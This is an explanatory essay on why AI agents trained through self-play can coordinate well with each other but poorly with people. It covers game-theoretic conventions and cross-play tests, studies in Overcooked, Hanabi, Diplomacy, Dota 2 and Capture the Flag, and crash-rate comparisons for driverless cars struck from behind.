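# AI agents that coordinate well with each other but poorly with humans

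## Why skill with machine partners need not carry over to people

Artificial agents increasingly share tasks with others, as when self-driving cars share roads, delivery robots share corridors with pedestrians, and game-playing programs join teams with people. Developers usually train such agents in simulation, because current learning methods need far more practice than a person does, and they often simulate the partners too. The agents can become very good at working with one another and still work badly with people. Researchers have studied this failure mostly in games, where they can measure it exactly. The explanation draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

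An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A *reward* is a number that measures success, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries out actions, and an algorithm shifts its policy toward those that bring higher returns. In *self-play*, the agent practises with copies of itself as partners or opponents.

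A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Some games have several. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, follow the philosopher David Lewis in treating a *convention* as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. Driving on the right and speaking French are both conventions.

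### What an equilibrium guarantees

Self-play became known for its success in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one side wins exactly what the other loses. It has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. A theorem John von Neumann published in 1928 explains why practice against a machine is enough to prepare for human opponents in these games.

Let u(π, σ) be the first player's average winnings when it follows policy π and its opponent follows σ. Every finite game of this kind has a value v. The first player has a policy π* that wins at least v on average against any opponent, and the second player has a policy σ* that concedes at most v to anyone. Equilibria consist of exactly such policies. Now take π* from one equilibrium and σ′ from another. Their result u(π*, σ′) is at least v, because π* secures v against everybody, and at most v, because σ′ never concedes more. So it equals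 v. Two programs could settle on different equilibria in training and lose nothing when they met, and a human opponent with strange habits cannot push the program below v either. (The guarantee does require that training has actually reached an equilibrium, and that there are only two players.)

In a *common-payoff game* all players receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest. If π* and ρ* form an equilibrium, then no other policy does better than π* with the partner ρ*, but this no longer guarantees anything about how well π* does with other partners.

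Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small decision trees to show how competing with a person differs from cooperating with one. In the competitive tree, a program goes right because it expects a payoff of 3 against a good opponent, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the program goes left because it and a good partner would each get 8, but the person makes a mistake and they each get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

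A partner does not have to make a mistake for this to happen, as an even smaller game shows.

### A passing game

Two walkers approach each other in a narrow corridor, and each keeps to their own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they collide and each scores 0.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
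| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Two agents are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right. Suppose a group of machines has learned to keep left, while the people in the building keep right. Let J(π, ρ) be the expected joint return of policies π and ρ. Then J(left, left) = 1 among the machines and J(right, right) = 1 among the people, but J(left, right) = 0 when a machine meets a person, even though each is following an equilibrium policy that works perfectly within its own group.

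In this game, only tossing a fair coin guarantees an average score of ½ with any partner, including an unfamiliar one. But two coin-tossers also average only ½ with each other, so training machines to maximise their joint score moves them away from this policy.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines two policies as belonging to the same convention if, when paired, they score within a small margin ε of the lower of their two self-play scores. Policies from different conventions fall short of that lower score by at least a larger margin δ. In the passing game, ε can be 0 and δ is 1. The left and right conventions have identical self-play scores but are as incompatible as the game allows, so an agent's self-play score can't be used to tell which convention it has learned.

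To find out, researchers pair agents that they trained separately, a test called *cross-play*. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas. One training run yields a joint policy π, with a policy π¹ for the first seat and π² for the second. For two runs π and ρ:

- self-play score: SP(π) = J(π¹, π²)
- cross-play score: XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)]

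The second formula averages over which agent takes which position. With S runs of the same method, the researchers average SP over the runs and XP over all pairs of different runs. The difference between the two averages measures how much the agents depend on habits they formed with their own training partners.

If five of ten runs of the passing game end up keeping left and five keeping right, the average self-play score is 1. Each run shares its side with four of the nine others, so the average cross-play score is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the gap is about 0.56. More generally, if a run ends on the left with probability q, two independent runs match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is one half when q = ½. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes this case, in which robots learn by self-play to swerve left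 or right and crash half the time with robots from another run.

Real gaps can be larger. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with the same method. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with each other.

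Hu and colleagues use cross-play as a cheap substitute for tests with people, reasoning that agents that fail with partners from other runs of the same training method are unlikely to succeed with strangers. But in the passing game, if every run keeps left (q = 1), average cross-play is a perfect 1 and the score with people who keep right is still 0. If the runs split five-five, average cross-play is poor, yet half of the agents would coordinate perfectly with those people. Cross-play detects disagreement among machines, so their agreement with people has to be measured separately.

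### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting trouble between self-trained agents and people rests on four premises:

1. Many cooperative tasks have several good solutions that do not mix.
2. Training among machines settles on one of them for reasons unrelated to human habits.
3. People arrive with habits of their own, which often belong to a different solution.
4. Neither side adapts before the mismatch has done its damage.

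When all four conditions hold, an agent's high score with machine partners is no evidence that it will score well with people. Whether each condition holds is an empirical question that depends on the task.

The number of good solutions varies from task to task. In one of Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, a speaker has to tell a listener which of three landmarks to walk to, using any of 20 meaningless symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, two separately trained pairs would use the same language about once in 6,840 tries. Other tasks have practically one good solution. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents on each of several kitchen layouts from the cooking game Overcooked. In the Cramped Room layout, the agents averaged 259 points in self-play and 257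 in cross-play. In Counter Circuit, they averaged 163 and 59.

The conventions that agents learn in training sometimes depend on chance. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten agents on a small road grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, traffic kept left in some and right in others, and an agent that was moved from one kind of traffic to the other earned much less. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017), simulated robots formed passing habits that depended largely on the network's starting values and the randomly generated training cases. Two similar robots passed each other on the right, as many pedestrians do, but two robots of different size and speed passed on the left, even though human passing rules don't depend on a walker's size.

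Separate training runs can also favor the same strategy every time. In the Stag Hunt, two players can each collect plants worth 1 point or together catch a stag worth 5 points to each. Early in training neither agent hunts well, so hunting alone is a waste of time, and both learn to collect plants instead. None of Lerer and Peysakhovich's ordinary self-play runs learned to hunt the stag. Their agents would coordinate perfectly in cross-play but would not help a human who tried to hunt it.

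Self-play does not always teach driving agents habits that work only with copies of themselves. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports on agents that used self-play to prepare for a move between cities such as Boston and Singapore. Across five independent runs, success rates and realism scores were about the same in cross-play as in self-play. Whether self-play produces such habits therefore has to be checked for each training set-up.

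People's habit of passing each other on a particular side is well documented. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, filmed pairs of volunteers walking toward each other in a corridor in Bordeaux. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* repeated the experiment in a virtual corridor with participants in Switzerland. It reports that 81% passed on the right in the French study and more than 95% did in the virtual one. Walkers in Japan favour the left. Moussaïd, Garnier and colleagues (2010), in *Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds*, trace such habits to reinforcement, in which a successful pass makes a walker more likely to choose the same side next time. *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians*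 shows why the bias helps. If each walker goes right with probability p, the probability that both choose the same side is p² + (1 − p)², as in the cross-play formula. It rises from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.82 at p = 0.9. Human conventions therefore develop through something much like self-play, but among people the machines did not train with.

People rely more on conventions in Hanabi than AI agents do. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) calculated how often each played card should fail if players took hints only literally, then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for human players and 21.7 for the most convention-reliant agents in the comparison. Those agents still scored higher, 24.16 against 18.52, so relying more on conventions does not necessarily mean playing better. The gap between people and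 agents was widest for hints that touch one card to indicate another. When such a hint named a colour, the difference was 61 points for people and 14 for the agents. The human players came from an online community that teaches a system of conventions, so casual players may well differ.

The premise about adaptation is the weakest. If the same two walkers meet every day, an agent that copies its partner's last choice fails only once with a person who always keeps right. Two agents that copy each other do worse, because after a mismatch both switch sides and mismatch again, indefinitely, as people do for a few seconds in real corridors. Choosing sides at random breaks the loop, with an average of one failed pass before the first success. A failed pass matters little in a corridor, but on a road it may be a crash. A policy can also cover more than one convention, as the October version of *ConventionPlay*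 allows, and so work with groups that follow different ones. The argument is therefore strongest for fixed policies in brief or dangerous encounters, and weakest where partners have time to learn.

### Causes of failure

A score of 0 in the corridor can have different causes. The robot and the person may follow conflicting conventions, with the robot keeping left and the person keeping right. The robot may have learned to keep right but be brittle, so that it freezes when a person drifts diagonally while reading a phone, because it has only met walkers who move in straight lines. Or the robot may keep right and handle every ordinary walker, but this person behaves differently because their partner is a machine, and stops dead to see what it will do.

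Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game to isolate brittleness. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Each button has its own pair of bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which of the two lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal. He needs no agreement with Alice, because whether the bulb's number is odd or even always identifies the animal. Yet Bobs trained in self-play failed with unfamiliar Alices, because each had learned only about the bulbs his own partner lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with all of them.

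Gessler and colleagues then applied the same idea to the kitchens. They recorded games between separately trained agents, stored every tenth situation, and started further self-play episodes from those situations. No agent trained with a stranger, so the agents could not have formed shared conventions by training together. In the Forced Coordination layout, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8. They conclude that agents coordinate poorly in Overcooked mostly because their training covers too few situations. That conclusion is too strong for some layouts. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score doubled from 96 to 198, but the gap fell only from 118 to 71, and something other than coverage may account for what remains.

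A change in human behaviour is harder to see in tests between machines, since no people take part. In the Bordeaux corridor experiment, volunteers only slightly preferred to pass on the right when the other person stood still, but the preference was much stronger when both were moving. If robots affect people in a similar way, this habit will be weaker around a robot that stops to let them by than recordings of moving pedestrians suggest. Such changes can also help the machine, as when people in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked sessions learned to keep out of a self-trained partner's way.

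The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. An agent that has learned the wrong convention needs information about the right one. Practice with a wider range of partners fixes brittleness without any human data. If people behave differently around machines, even a perfect record of how people work with each other will be misleading, and only data on people working with machines will help.

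These failures differ from plain incompetence, which already shows up in self-play. To rule incompetence out, Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of the 22 versions of their training code before looking at cross-play, because the agents those versions produced scored poorly with their own partners. People's inconsistency also has to be separated out. Suppose, with the French figure as a rough guide, that people in the passing game keep right 81% of the time. A robot that keeps left scores 0.19 with them, while one that keeps right, the best possible fixed policy, scores 0.81. People's inconsistency accounts for 0.19 of the left-keeping robot's shortfall from a perfect score of 1, and its choice of side accounts for the other 0.62.

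Conflicting interests are a separate problem. If passing on the left were worth 2 to the robot and 1 to the person, and passing on the right were worth the reverse, each might hold out for the side it preferred even while knowing what the other intended. This conflict can't arise in a common-payoff game, because all players receive the same payoff, but it does arise in real traffic. Two drivers at a merge both want to avoid a collision, but each would also like to go first.

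## What happened when self-trained game agents met human partners

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues tested the argument on people. They built a simplified version of Overcooked, a common-payoff game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to work around each other. Many later researchers have reused their kitchens and their way of testing.

### The kitchen experiment

The cooks make onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving area, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. A test game lasts 400 steps. The five layouts make different demands:

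- **Cramped Room** is a small space with one pot, where the cooks easily bump into each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, point out that players can score well here without much coordination.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a separate area with everything needed to make soup. One cook is closer to the onions and the other is closer to the serving area, so they do best by dividing the work.
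- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop that jams if the cooks walk in opposite directions.
- **Forced Coordination** puts the onions and dishes on one side of a counter and the pots and serving area on the other, so neither cook can make soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop around a counter. Passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it, but the trick isn't obvious.

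Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play in pairs. They discarded incomplete and very poor games, which left 12 to 17 games per layout, and split these at random into two sets. They trained one model on each set by *behaviour cloning*, which means fitting the model to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. One model, B, served as a practice partner, and the other, H, was a *human proxy* that stood in for live people in tests.

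Only one agent, included as a reference, was deliberately trained with H, so no other agent's good score with H could come from practice with that exact partner. But H and B learned from the same pool of players, so H is probably closer to B than a live person is. Both models also played poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. According to *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, a later project that reused them, such models have limited ability to imitate the many styles of natural human play.

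The comparison included two kinds of agent trained without human data. One learned by self-play and the other by *population-based training*. In this version of population-based training, three agents practised with one another, and the algorithm periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best that had slightly altered training settings.

A third agent learned to play with B. A *best response* to a partner ρ is a policy BR(ρ) that scores at least as well with ρ as any other policy: J(BR(ρ), ρ) ≥ J(π, ρ) for every π. Because B never changes, the learner can treat it as part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can approximate BR(B). In most layouts, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to cook and relied on the model to earn the points. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's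 copy of itself with B. They skipped this step in Forced Coordination, where an idle cook earns nothing.

They also trained a reference agent directly with H, to estimate the best score anyone could reach with that partner. This makes it possible to split a self-trained agent's loss into two parts. If S is the self-trained policy, then

J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(BR(H), H)] + [J(BR(H), H) − J(S, H)].

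The first bracket is the loss from H's slow or clumsy play, which would occur even with an ideal partner. The second is the loss from S being the wrong partner for H.

Both parts were substantial. Two self-trained agents scored higher together than the reference agent did with H, and the reference agent scored well above the self-trained agents with H. Carroll and colleagues present the scores as bar charts, and with H as the partner the usual order, from worst to best, was:

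1. the self-play and population-trained agents
2. B itself, playing as an agent
3. the agent trained with B
4. the reference agent trained with H

A simple imitation of ordinary players was thus usually a better partner for H than agents that excelled with agents like themselves. In one seating arrangement of Asymmetric Advantages, however, a self-trained agent scored higher with H than with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agent had not mastered H's role through reinforcement learning.

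### The trial with live players

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one of three agents: the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the agent trained with B. The agent trained with B scored significantly higher overall than either of the others, and in some layouts it also outscored pairs of humans. But its lead was smaller than in simulation. It scored highest of the three agents in three layouts, and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining layouts. Carroll and colleagues attribute its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the poor quality of B in those layouts.

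They suggest that the gap was smaller because live people adapt and H does not. In Coordination Ring, a self-trained agent usually relied on both players moving in one direction, and it kept colliding with a person who went the other way until the person gave in. The agent trained with B could lead or follow. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-trained agents used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while their human partners filled the bottom one.

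These episodes support the premises that kitchens have several workable routines and that people's routines differ from machines'. The premise that neither side adapts in time does not fully hold, because one side did adapt and recovered part of the loss.

In Cramped Room, the agent trained with B beat both self-trained agents in the live trial, even though Gessler and colleagues later found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play in that layout. Carroll and colleagues noticed a habit that may explain this. After picking up a soup, the self-trained agents kept going right and then down, even when a person was standing in the top right corner and going down first would have avoided that person. If separate runs all learn the same route, cross-play can't reveal the problem. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two teams used different training code.

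The trial has two weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because the recording was too short or the person did nothing, and many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They guess that these participants, who knew their partner was a machine, were trying to find out what would make it fail. With those games included, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06). They also improved their training settings after the trial and reran the simulations but not the human trial, so the agents people played with differed slightly from those in the simulated results.

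### Wrong expectations or too little practice

It is less clear why practice with B helped. B plays more erratically than a self-trained agent, so a learner that practises with it sees a wider range of situations. That might explain the improvement even if B does not resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also make agents more robust and had not solved the problem. But their population had only three agents, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, add that agents in a common-payoff game tend to grow alike when they train together.

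Better evidence comes from a planning program that needed no training. At each step it worked out a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, made its own first move, saw what its partner did and planned again. Because it could plan from any situation, it couldn't fail simply because a situation was unfamiliar. Its score still fell far below the reference level when its partner was H, mostly because its plans assumed the partner would move at the best possible speed, and H was much slower. So a false assumption about the partner can lower the score even when lack of training isn't the problem. The assumption need not involve a convention, though, since slow play is hardly one. The calculation was feasible in only two layouts.

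Later work has confirmed the main finding but changed the explanation. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play twenty one-minute games with partners from several training methods, and paid them ten cents per dish delivered. Agents trained with a model cloned from human play again delivered significantly more dishes with people than self-play agents. People also preferred them to agents from a population of 32, though they did not deliver significantly more dishes than those agents. An agent trained with a varied pool of frozen artificial partners, and no human data, outperformed all of these.

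Strouse and colleagues also measured how evenly players used two pots. People used them almost equally, and so did the agent trained with the varied pool. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot, including those trained with a human model. This preference fits Carroll and colleagues' account of why self-trained agents fail, but training with a human model evidently does not always remove it.

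Gessler and colleagues found that wider practice closes much of the gap between machines in these kitchens, which led them to question Overcooked as a test of coordination. Their finding also favours brittleness, the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. Carroll and colleagues' experiment showed that self-trained agents can be poor partners for people, but it could not show how much of the problem came from convention and how much from brittleness.

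### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game about the conquest of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the no-press version they can't exchange messages, so they can form alliances only through their moves. The full game has seven players, but a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, uses the same map and almost the same rules, so researchers can change the number of players while keeping most of the game fixed.

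Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent named DORA for each version of Diplomacy, using self-play and no human games. For the two-player version, they invited top players to practise against DORA as much as they liked before playing games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

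This is the kind of result one would expect from von Neumann's theorem, although DORA had not reached an equilibrium. A program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained purely to beat DORA won about 90% of the time. The invited players did not exploit DORA's weaknesses well enough to win.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues seated one copy of an agent, the newcomer, with six copies of another. If the game ends in a draw, a player with C supply centres scores C² divided by the sum of every player's squared centre count. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier agents built with human data, and SearchBot is much stronger than DipNet. The "human-started" agent used the same kind of self-play training as DORA but began from networks that had learned from human games.

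| Newcomer | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DipNet** | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| **SearchBot** | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **DORA** | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| **Human-started agent** | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, somewhat below an equal share of 14.3%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. If either agent had simply been stronger, it should have scored above 14.3% when playing alone against six of the other. A lone newcomer is not always at a disadvantage, since the human-started agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. DORA did score above an equal share against six of the weak DipNets, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same six.

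Both newcomers can do badly because of how attacks work in the game. Units are equally strong, so taking a defended province usually requires one unit to attack while another supports it, and the support only counts if it names the exact move the attacker makes. Suppose two allies want to take a province from a third player. Either ally can attack while the other supports, and each arrangement works well if both allies follow it. But if both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nothing moves.

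When one player who follows one set of such habits joins six who follow another, the newcomer has nobody to work with, while each of the six has five partners. The same happens if the groups are swapped. Since one player's losses are the others' gains, the six also benefit from the newcomer's isolation. Games with more than two players don't always have this problem. Self-play has produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players don't have to form alliances to make progress.

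The experiment strongly supports the premise that a task can have several good but incompatible solutions, and it also supports the premise that training leads to one of them for reasons unrelated to human habits. Two DORA agents trained separately with the same method were nearly as incompatible with each other as DORA was with SearchBot. One scored 7.5% when playing against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% in the reverse test.

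The DORA experiment provides only indirect evidence about people, because agents built from human data stood in for them in the seven-player games. It therefore can't show how people would adapt to DORA, or whether they would play differently against a machine. Conflicting conventions are the most natural explanation for the scores, but brittleness may contribute, since a DORA agent playing with unfamiliar agents will face positions that never arose in its training. The next generation of Diplomacy agents appeared in 2022. As *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains, they began self-play from a model of human play instead of from scratch.

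### Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

Two well-known successes seem to contradict these results. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one policy to control a team. It practised against its current self in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games.

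Those results concern human opponents. When one program controls all five heroes, its team acts much like a single player in a two-player zero-sum game, the setting where self-play works best. The evidence about human teammates comes from an exhibition at the same event. According to OpenAI (2019), the agents could play on teams with people although they had trained only with copies of themselves, and the developers were very surprised at how well this worked. Testers said they felt supported by their machine teammates, and one said a hero the program controlled had died trying to help her. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 18,689 people later tried the cooperative mode.

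None of this measures coordination. In the exhibition, both sides were mixed teams of people and machines, so a mixed team was bound to win.

The evidence from Capture the Flag is better. Two teams in a maze or an open landscape try to steal each other's flag, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together, drawing teammates and opponents from the group and generating a new map for every game. In a tournament with human players, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a team of two people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only about 5% of the time. DeepMind (2019), which ran the tournament with 40 people, reports that in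 a survey the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the agents' individual skill, rather than their coordination with people, may explain such successes. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agents tagged opponents with 80% accuracy, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. When they lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did, so better aim was only part of their advantage. But they present this as a test of the agents' own strength, which leaves open what makes an agent a good teammate for a person.

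A rough calculation can test the reply further. If draws are ignored, two equally skilled pairs of agents each have 1 to 1 odds of winning. Replacing one agent with a person lowered that pair's odds to about 1 to 19. If replacing the second agent lowered them by the same factor, two people would beat two agents about once in 362 games. That is consistent with the tournament, in which no all-human team won. Individual skill alone could therefore explain these results, with no added benefit or harm from mixing people and agents. The data are too coarse to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

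In Overcooked, self-trained agents were also quick and efficient cooks, yet they were worse partners than an agent trained with a human model. Speed helps little when an agent is waiting at the wrong pot. In Dota 2 or Capture the Flag, a player who fights well helps almost any team, even one that doesn't share its habits, so the premise that good strategies are incompatible with each other is weaker in these games. Strouse and colleagues similarly distinguish competitive team games, where training in a population can produce agents that cooperate with people, from games where the shared payoff depends entirely on working together, where it has not produced robust partners.

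Training for Capture the Flag also went beyond plain self-play, because the agents had to cope with changing maps and teammates of different ability. That variety should make them less brittle, but it could not have taught them a specifically human convention, since no people took part in training.

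## Driverless cars struck from behind

In games, researchers can choose which agents train together and who plays with whom, but on public roads they mostly have to work from crash reports. A common real-world example of machines that work badly with people is the overcautious driverless car that stops where no human driver would and is hit by the car behind. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) made an early version of this case, arguing from the crash rates of two test fleets that driverless cars may be partly responsible even for crashes that are largely the other driver's fault.

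The example bears on machine-trained agents only if drivers hit driverless cars from behind more often than they hit each other, if they do so because the cars surprise them, and if the surprising behaviour comes from practice with machines. Researchers can use crash records to test the first condition fairly well and the second indirectly, but the records contain no information about training.

### Test cars in California, 2014 to 2020

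California requires companies that test automated cars on public roads to report every collision, however slight, within ten days, and to report each year how many miles the cars drove themselves. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, used these records up to March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted testing. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles of automated driving, and these collisions made up 73% of the crashes the cars had while driving themselves.

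Goodall took the human rate from a study that had put cameras and motion sensors in the private cars of more than 3,500 Americans between 2012 and 2014. The study captured even small bumps, which police records mostly miss because drivers rarely report them. The volunteers included too many young and old drivers, so Goodall weighted the age groups to match the country's licensed drivers, which gave a rate of 3.6 rear impacts per million miles. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of rates that fit the data reasonably well, were 14.2 to 20.7 for the test cars and 3.0 to 4.3 for people, so chance alone can't explain the gap.

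Location explains part of the difference between the test cars and human drivers. In the camera study, people were struck from behind at a rate of 0.6 on moderately built-up residential streets, 1.5 on interstates and similar highways, and 7.6 in business and industrial districts, where there is more traffic to stop for. The test cars spent much of their time in areas like these districts. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, tested mostly along commercial roads in suburban Mountain View. Its rate was 10.4, about 1.4 times the human rate in business districts, and the two intervals overlap. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, tested mostly in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. Goodall had no good human baseline for such a dense city centre. The camera study has an "urban" category with a rate of 6.6, but that figure is based on about five crashes and its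 interval runs from 2 to 16.

Goodall separated impacts on stopped cars from impacts on moving ones to look for an effect of the cars' own behaviour. If the cars braked in an unexpected way, drivers should mostly hit them while they were still moving. If they stopped at an unexpected moment or place, drivers should mostly hit them after they had stopped. Stopped cars accounted for 58 of 113 impacts, which is weak evidence by itself for either explanation, and the comparison with human drivers is more informative.

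| Rear impacts per million miles | Car stopped | Car moving |
|---|---|---|
| **People in business districts** | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| **All test cars** | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| **Waymo test cars (estimate)** | 8 | 2 |
| **Cruise test cars (estimate)** | 13 | 31 |

Other drivers rear-ended stopped self-driving test cars about five times as often as stopped cars driven by people. For moving cars, the ratio was about 1.3, and the difference was not statistically significant. Goodall concluded that if the self-driving cars' behaviour contributes to these crashes, where and when they stop is a more likely cause than how hard they brake.

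That conclusion fits Waymo much better than Cruise. Goodall reports that 37 of Waymo's 47 impacts happened while the car was stopped, compared with 20 of Cruise's 67. The estimates in the table are these counts divided by the mileage implied by each company's overall rate. Drivers hit Waymo's cars less often than they hit human-driven cars when the cars were moving, but more than four times as often when the cars were stopped. Most of Cruise's impacts happened while its cars were moving, so awkward braking remains a possible cause, as does dense downtown traffic. The average for all test cars is close to the human figure for moving cars only because it combines two very different fleets.

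A rate per mile also doesn't show whether a car is hit because it stops in odd places or because it stops more often. A car that halts completely at every stop sign, and before every right turn on a red light, gives the driver behind more chances to hit it than a car that rolls through. In that case, drivers would be surprised by how strictly the car follows the law. Many of the test cars were turning right when another vehicle hit them, but Goodall could not check this explanation because the camera study has no matching figure for human drivers turning right. He also cautions that most crashes involving automated cars happen at low speed and do little damage.

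### Fifty million miles without a driver

The California test cars usually had a person at the wheel who could take over. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published a study of cars with nobody in the driver's seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. It left out interstates and freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

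In crashes between two vehicles, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, or 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 1.03. Because the interval just includes 1, the study does not firmly establish that Waymo's rate is lower, but it does make the much higher rate implied by the popular example unlikely.

Waymos hit the vehicle in front only twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Among human drivers, the rates of hitting the vehicle in front and being hit from behind are equal by definition, since every such crash has one driver in front and one behind.

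Teoh and colleagues' human baseline is less closely matched to the driverless cars' driving conditions than Goodall's. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of people's crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no mileage data by speed limit. The direction of the error is hard to guess, because busy city streets produce more rear impacts, as the camera study shows, but slow streets produce fewer that people would report.

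### Two definitions of a crash

The two studies counted different kinds of crashes, so the drop from 17.2 to 0.26 can't be read as a 66-fold improvement. Goodall counted any contact, with or without damage. The IIHS study counted only crashes that would normally be reported to the police, because its figures for human drivers came from police records.

Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of all their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Repair costs could not show how serious a crash was, because a light knock can break an expensive sensor. To make the two sides of the comparison match, the researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents that were not really crashes, then read the remaining 736 reports from all companies. They judged whether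 a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported each incident to the police, and counted the 159 for which the answer was "yes" or "maybe".

These judgements are subjective, but they correlate with police involvement, which the reports mention in 68% of the crashes that the researchers marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". Teoh and colleagues take this to mean that their count of automated-car crashes is, if anything, too high.

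The filter removes most crashes of the kind Goodall counted. It kept only 53 of the 262 reported crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, and 61 of the 429 in which the automated car was standing still. The definition affects the rate for human drivers just as clearly, from 3.6 per million miles in the camera study to 0.43 in the police records.

A rough calculation suggests that part of the drop is real. If a fifth of the impacts on Waymo's test cars had been serious enough to report, the earlier rate of 10.4 would fall to about 2.1, still about eight times the later rate of 0.26. But the one-fifth figure comes from later years and several companies, and the test cars drove on different roads with a person on board.

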